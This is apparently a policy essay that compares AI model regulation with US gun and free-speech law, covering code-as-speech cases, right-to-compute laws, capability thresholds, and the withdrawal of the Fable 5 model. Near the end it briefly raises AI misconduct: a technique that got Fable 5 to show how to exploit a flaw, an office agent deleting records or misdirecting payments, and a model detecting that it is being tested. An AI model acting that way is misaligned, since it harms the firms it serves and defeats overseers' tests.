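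The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The company Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment covers code only when someone uses it to express or communicate ideas. She rejected the comparison with music because code, unlike a score, can perform a task. Judges therefore have to ask who is communicating with whom, through what sort of code and for what purpose. The company lost because it didn't describe its files in enough detail in its complaint for the court to answer those questions.

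Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

Under Krause's approach, a model's weights (its trained parameters) would probably have a weak claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights or can read them.

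Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that a model trained to express a company's values might qualify as speech. Anthropic writes a constitution for Claude and trains the model to hold the values in it, and the Supreme Court has treated a designer's wedding websites as "pure speech". But this argument protects Claude's values much better than its ability to find software flaws, which was the government's concern.

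A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that a company's choices about training data and guardrails are editorial decisions. Lyons (2026) also thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot answers, but reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to say so, and that the case settled.

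Even if Barthold is right, a government could probably still restrict help with a cyberattack. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a law against distributing it, because Congress was targeting what the program could do. A capability threshold similarly targets what an AI model can do.

Free-speech law can also limit disclosure duties, because a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute argues in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs more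 transparency about AI systems.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts rather than judgements. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses give opinions about risks to children. SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risks, which involves more judgement than a list of data sources and may be harder to defend. Moving the compute threshold wouldn't help, because the objection is to what covered companies have to say.

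Users have also tried speech arguments. Legion, the company that sued over the Fable 5 shutdown, called the models "informational materials", which American sanctions law exempts from presidential controls. The Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department used a different statute, which lacks that exemption. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in March in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the ruling did not give anyone a right to a model. AEI's *Of free speech claims and supply chain risks* describes it as a ruling about "broad punitive measures" against a company.

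### A right to compute

Some state legislators want to create a right directly. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local governments restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The Act counts machine learning as a computing resource. The right doesn't depend on how many people use a tool, so it could protect a model from the day it is released.

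The law is still much weaker than the Second Amendment. It doesn't bind the federal government, and a later legislature can repeal it. It also covers only "lawful purposes", so legislators could try to shrink the right by making more purposes unlawful. This is similar to the circularity Breyer found in the common-use test.

Barkley and Chinault, who campaign for right-to-compute laws, found that only Montana had one in a survey in *Right to compute explained*. New Hampshire legislators rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026), and a bill there also failed (Citizens Count, *HB 1124*, 2026). Barkley and Chinault oppose compute thresholds even when they cover only the largest developers, because legislatures can later lower them.

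Others argue from the Second Amendment itself. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a July 2026 essay from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, calls the amendment "the better fit" for dangerous technology, on the grounds that it favours spreading such technology widely and trusting the good uses to outweigh the bad. The investor Katherine Boyle makes a historical version of the argument in *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025). She observes that this is the only amendment to give Americans a right to a specific technology, though she accepts that most technology has no such protection.

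For the Second Amendment to protect an AI model, the model would have to count as "Arms". A program built to break into computers might count as a weapon, but it is hard to say the same of a chatbot that also plans school lessons. *Heller* also lets governments ban M-16s, so the models that most worry officials would have the weakest claim to protection. Open Source Defense's argument is closer to the view of Judge Green, who in 1840 wanted citizens to have weapons that could resist an oppressive government.

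The political argument for wide access is stronger. If only the government and a few trusted companies can use the best models, everyone else depends on their good behaviour. But wide access helps only where defence keeps up with attack. That may be the case in computer security, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but owning a model that designs pathogens would not protect anyone from a pathogen made by someone else.

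### Abilities that change after the test

A shotgun works much the same after it leaves the factory unless someone physically modifies it. A model can become more capable even if no one alters it, because someone publishes a better tool or a better way to prompt it, and further training can change it more. *The open weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes export controls for focusing on the creation of models when most capability spreads later, through fine-tuning and use.

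The law on gun kits offers a partial answer, since ATF judged one kit by how quickly a beginner could finish it. An AI regulator could test a model after a fixed amount of improvement, such as a month's work by two engineers with $50,000 of computing. If the model scored 45 per cent on a cyberattack test when released and 65 per cent after that month, the regulator would treat it as having crossed a 60 per cent threshold.

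ATF's tester knew what a finished pistol looked like, but AI testers have to guess which improvements people will invent. Each buyer of a gun kit also has to finish the gun themselves, whereas one skilled person can improve an open-weight model and give everyone the result. The regulator would therefore have to base the test's budget on what the most capable person or group likely to publish an improved model could do, and repeat the test as methods improve.

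### Common use within days

The AR-15 took decades to reach 16 million owners, and stun guns took decades to reach the 200,000 that Justice Alito counted. People adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, according to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) in *Open-Access AI*. If a company offers a new model to 200 million existing users, it will match Alito's figure once one in a thousand of them tries it.

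A prevalence test borrowed from *Heller* would protect almost any model that a large company releases, before anyone had learned much about it. Breyer's worry about legislators acting too late is more serious for AI than for guns, because legislators might have only a weekend to act before a model is widely used.

Legion's lawsuit suggests that businesses come to rely on a model quickly. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* calculates that Fable 5 had been out for a little over three days when Anthropic withdrew it. Legion still called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and said it could never recover the ground it lost.

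That seems exaggerated, because Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 on the same evening and everybody could still use older models. But a company can rebuild its product around a new model in days. That is a good reason to give users notice and time to switch, but a poor one for exempting the model from regulation.

A prevalence test that measured time as well as numbers, as the American food rule does, would still be hard to apply to AI. A regulator might accept five years of wide use without serious harm as evidence that a model is safe, but developers usually replace a model long before then, and its successor would have no record of its own.

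The EU's approach in Annex XIII, which treats a large number of business users as a reason to impose more duties, suits AI better. A fault in one update can reach all of a model's users at once, whereas sixteen million rifles can't all develop the same new fault overnight.

### Withdrawing a model and recalling a gun

The 1994 law left millions of old magazines in private hands, and ATF needed owners to give up their bump stocks. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone at once without users having to hand anything in.

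A government can therefore reverse a decision to allow or withdraw a hosted model. It can leave the model on the market until there is evidence of harm, then order it withdrawn, and restore it if the evidence turns out to be wrong. This weakens the case for strict limits before release. But withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen the weights or distilled the dangerous ability into another model, and it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Because withdrawal is easy, it is also tempting to order it hastily.

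Once an open-weight model is published, nobody can recall the copies. Old gun magazines wear out and somebody has to manufacture new ones, but a model can be copied indefinitely, so a ban on a published model would face an unlimited stock from the first day.

The best reply is that people still need hardware to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least ten. Most people would have to rent chips or use a hosting company, and regulators can make both kinds of business follow a rule. But if the parameters are compressed to half a byte each, the model needs only three chips, which a determined group could buy. Limits on hosting would therefore stop casual misuse more reliably than a planned attack.

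The history of encryption suggests that ease of copying can matter more than legal rights. A commenter on Open Source Defense's essay wrote that encryption's supporters won "by being impossible to stop more than any legal argument". The first of the two appeals court rulings on encryption code fits this view, because people went on using encryption even after the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place.

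### Evidence before release

Courts usually judge a weapon years after people first buy it. By then, the courts can look at who owns it, which crimes involve it and whether it has helped anyone, as Jaime Caetano's stun gun helped her. Someone who tests an AI model before release has only laboratory results and forecasts. The tester can prevent the first attack, but has to decide without evidence from attacks or ordinary use.

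Testing before sale is normal for other dangerous products. American regulators, for example, approve aircraft designs and new medicines in advance. The comparison with aircraft and medicines fits an AI model with a specific danger that testers know how to measure. It fits a general-purpose model less well, because a medicine's maker names the disease it treats, while an AI developer can't list everything customers will do with the model.

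Free-speech law complicates mandatory approval for AI models in a way it doesn't for aircraft. The professors in the encryption cases objected to needing permission before they published, and American judges are especially suspicious of such requirements. If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, mandatory approval may be the hardest kind of AI rule to defend, even though it would be most useful for open-weight models.

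Legislators could reduce this conflict by requiring a test but not permission. A developer would submit the model, wait a fixed time and then release it unless officials persuaded a judge to block the release. Barkley and Chinault would still object to the wait, but the government would bear the burden of proof, as they want.

Governments can also combine early tests with later evidence. The terms for Fable 5's return included both, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Regulators could use reports of malicious use to check whether the early tests had predicted misuse.

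### Harmless and dangerous abilities in one product

A rifle does one thing, but the same AI model can draft a contract, explain a poem and find a flaw in a hospital's network. Legion used Fable 5 to build software for lawyers, but lost access to the model because of a fault related to hacking.

The challengers to New Jersey's law on printable guns called it vague, as the plaintiffs in Columbus had, but Krause disagreed. The law covers a file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, "irrespective of any other uses it may have", and whether a particular file can do that is a factual question that juries can answer. Her ruling supports capability thresholds, which also define a limit by what software can do.

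A file for printing a pistol has few other uses, while a general-purpose AI model has many. A ban on every model that can help somebody make a gun might be as clear as a ban on such files, but it would cover nearly every capable general-purpose model. A threshold for these models therefore works better if crossing it triggers safeguards for dangerous requests and leaves the model available for other uses.

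Gun owners could fairly reply that their weapons have mixed uses too. The same gun can stop a burglar or kill a shopkeeper, and the law separates these uses by regulating people, places and conduct. Guns might even have built-in safeguards. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes a proposal for "limited-target firearms", whose AI would stop them firing at blatantly illegal targets. Such a gun would block some uses and allow others, much as a classifier does for a chatbot.

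Safeguards can't always separate good requests from bad ones. Steptoe reports that the technique behind the June order got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. Defenders need to find flaws, and they often need to show how a flaw could be exploited to prove that it is serious enough to fix. An attacker's request may look the same, so the developer has to know something about the user. This approach fails for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards, so any limit has to depend on the model's underlying ability.

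The wording of a safeguard rule also matters. Montana requires a risk policy when certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, but exempts chatbots with an acceptable-use policy that prohibits unlawful content. A developer can meet that condition with a written policy, whether or not the model refuses anything.

### Armed robots and AI agents

Legal scholars who connect AI with the Second Amendment have mostly written about armed machines. Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, argues that the amendment protects more than the weapons people carry in their hands, so robotic weapons could become "Arms". Terzian also suggests a right to employ a bodyguard, "whether human or robot". Szymanski (2021), in *Gunba Control*, considers a drone that guards the outside of a house, an armed robot dog for use in public and an armed indoor robot. Szymanski concludes that the indoor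 robot could conceivably be protected. Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, expects such weapons to reach consumers because so much military technology already has.

These scholars ask whether a weapon keeps its protection when software aims or fires it, not how to limit a general-purpose model. The Next Web's *Does the right to bear arms cover AI guns and killer robots?* (2021) describes a home-made sentry gun controlled from a laptop, but that use would not make every laptop an arm. A court could protect the household robot and still let a legislature regulate the model inside it when a company sells that model for other work.

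The Next Web also mentions a rule that is more useful for AI. Americans generally may not protect property with a spring gun, a firearm rigged to shoot whoever trips a wire. The same shotgun may be legal in its owner's hands, but the trap is unlawful because no person decides whether to fire, so it will shoot a postman as readily as a burglar. An AI sentry might tell them apart, and The Next Web suggests it could be safer than a frightened human, but someone would have to show that it could tell them apart reliably.

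An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can act without a person approving each step. Most of the thresholds AI companies set for weapons and cyberattacks are based on how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm, so they can miss harm that no user intended. For example, an office agent with access to a firm's payments and records might be unable to give a criminal any useful information. It would pass a test of how much it helps with weapons, but it might still delete the records or pay the wrong people while trying to finish its work.

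One reply is that a person always sets the agent going and can be held responsible, like the owner of a spring gun. That works when the person could foresee the harm. But an agent's user may have no idea what it will do next, and in *Staples* the Supreme Court required proof that a gun owner knew what his rifle could do. Terzian's comparison of a robot to a bodyguard is similarly incomplete, because prosecutors can charge a human bodyguard but not a robot.

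Regulators could borrow the principle behind the spring-gun rule and limit what an agent may do without approval. For example, the office agent could prepare payments, but an employee would have to authorise them. Testers would also need to find out what the agent tends to do without direction. This is harder than measuring its ability, partly because a model, unlike a rifle, can detect that it is being tested.
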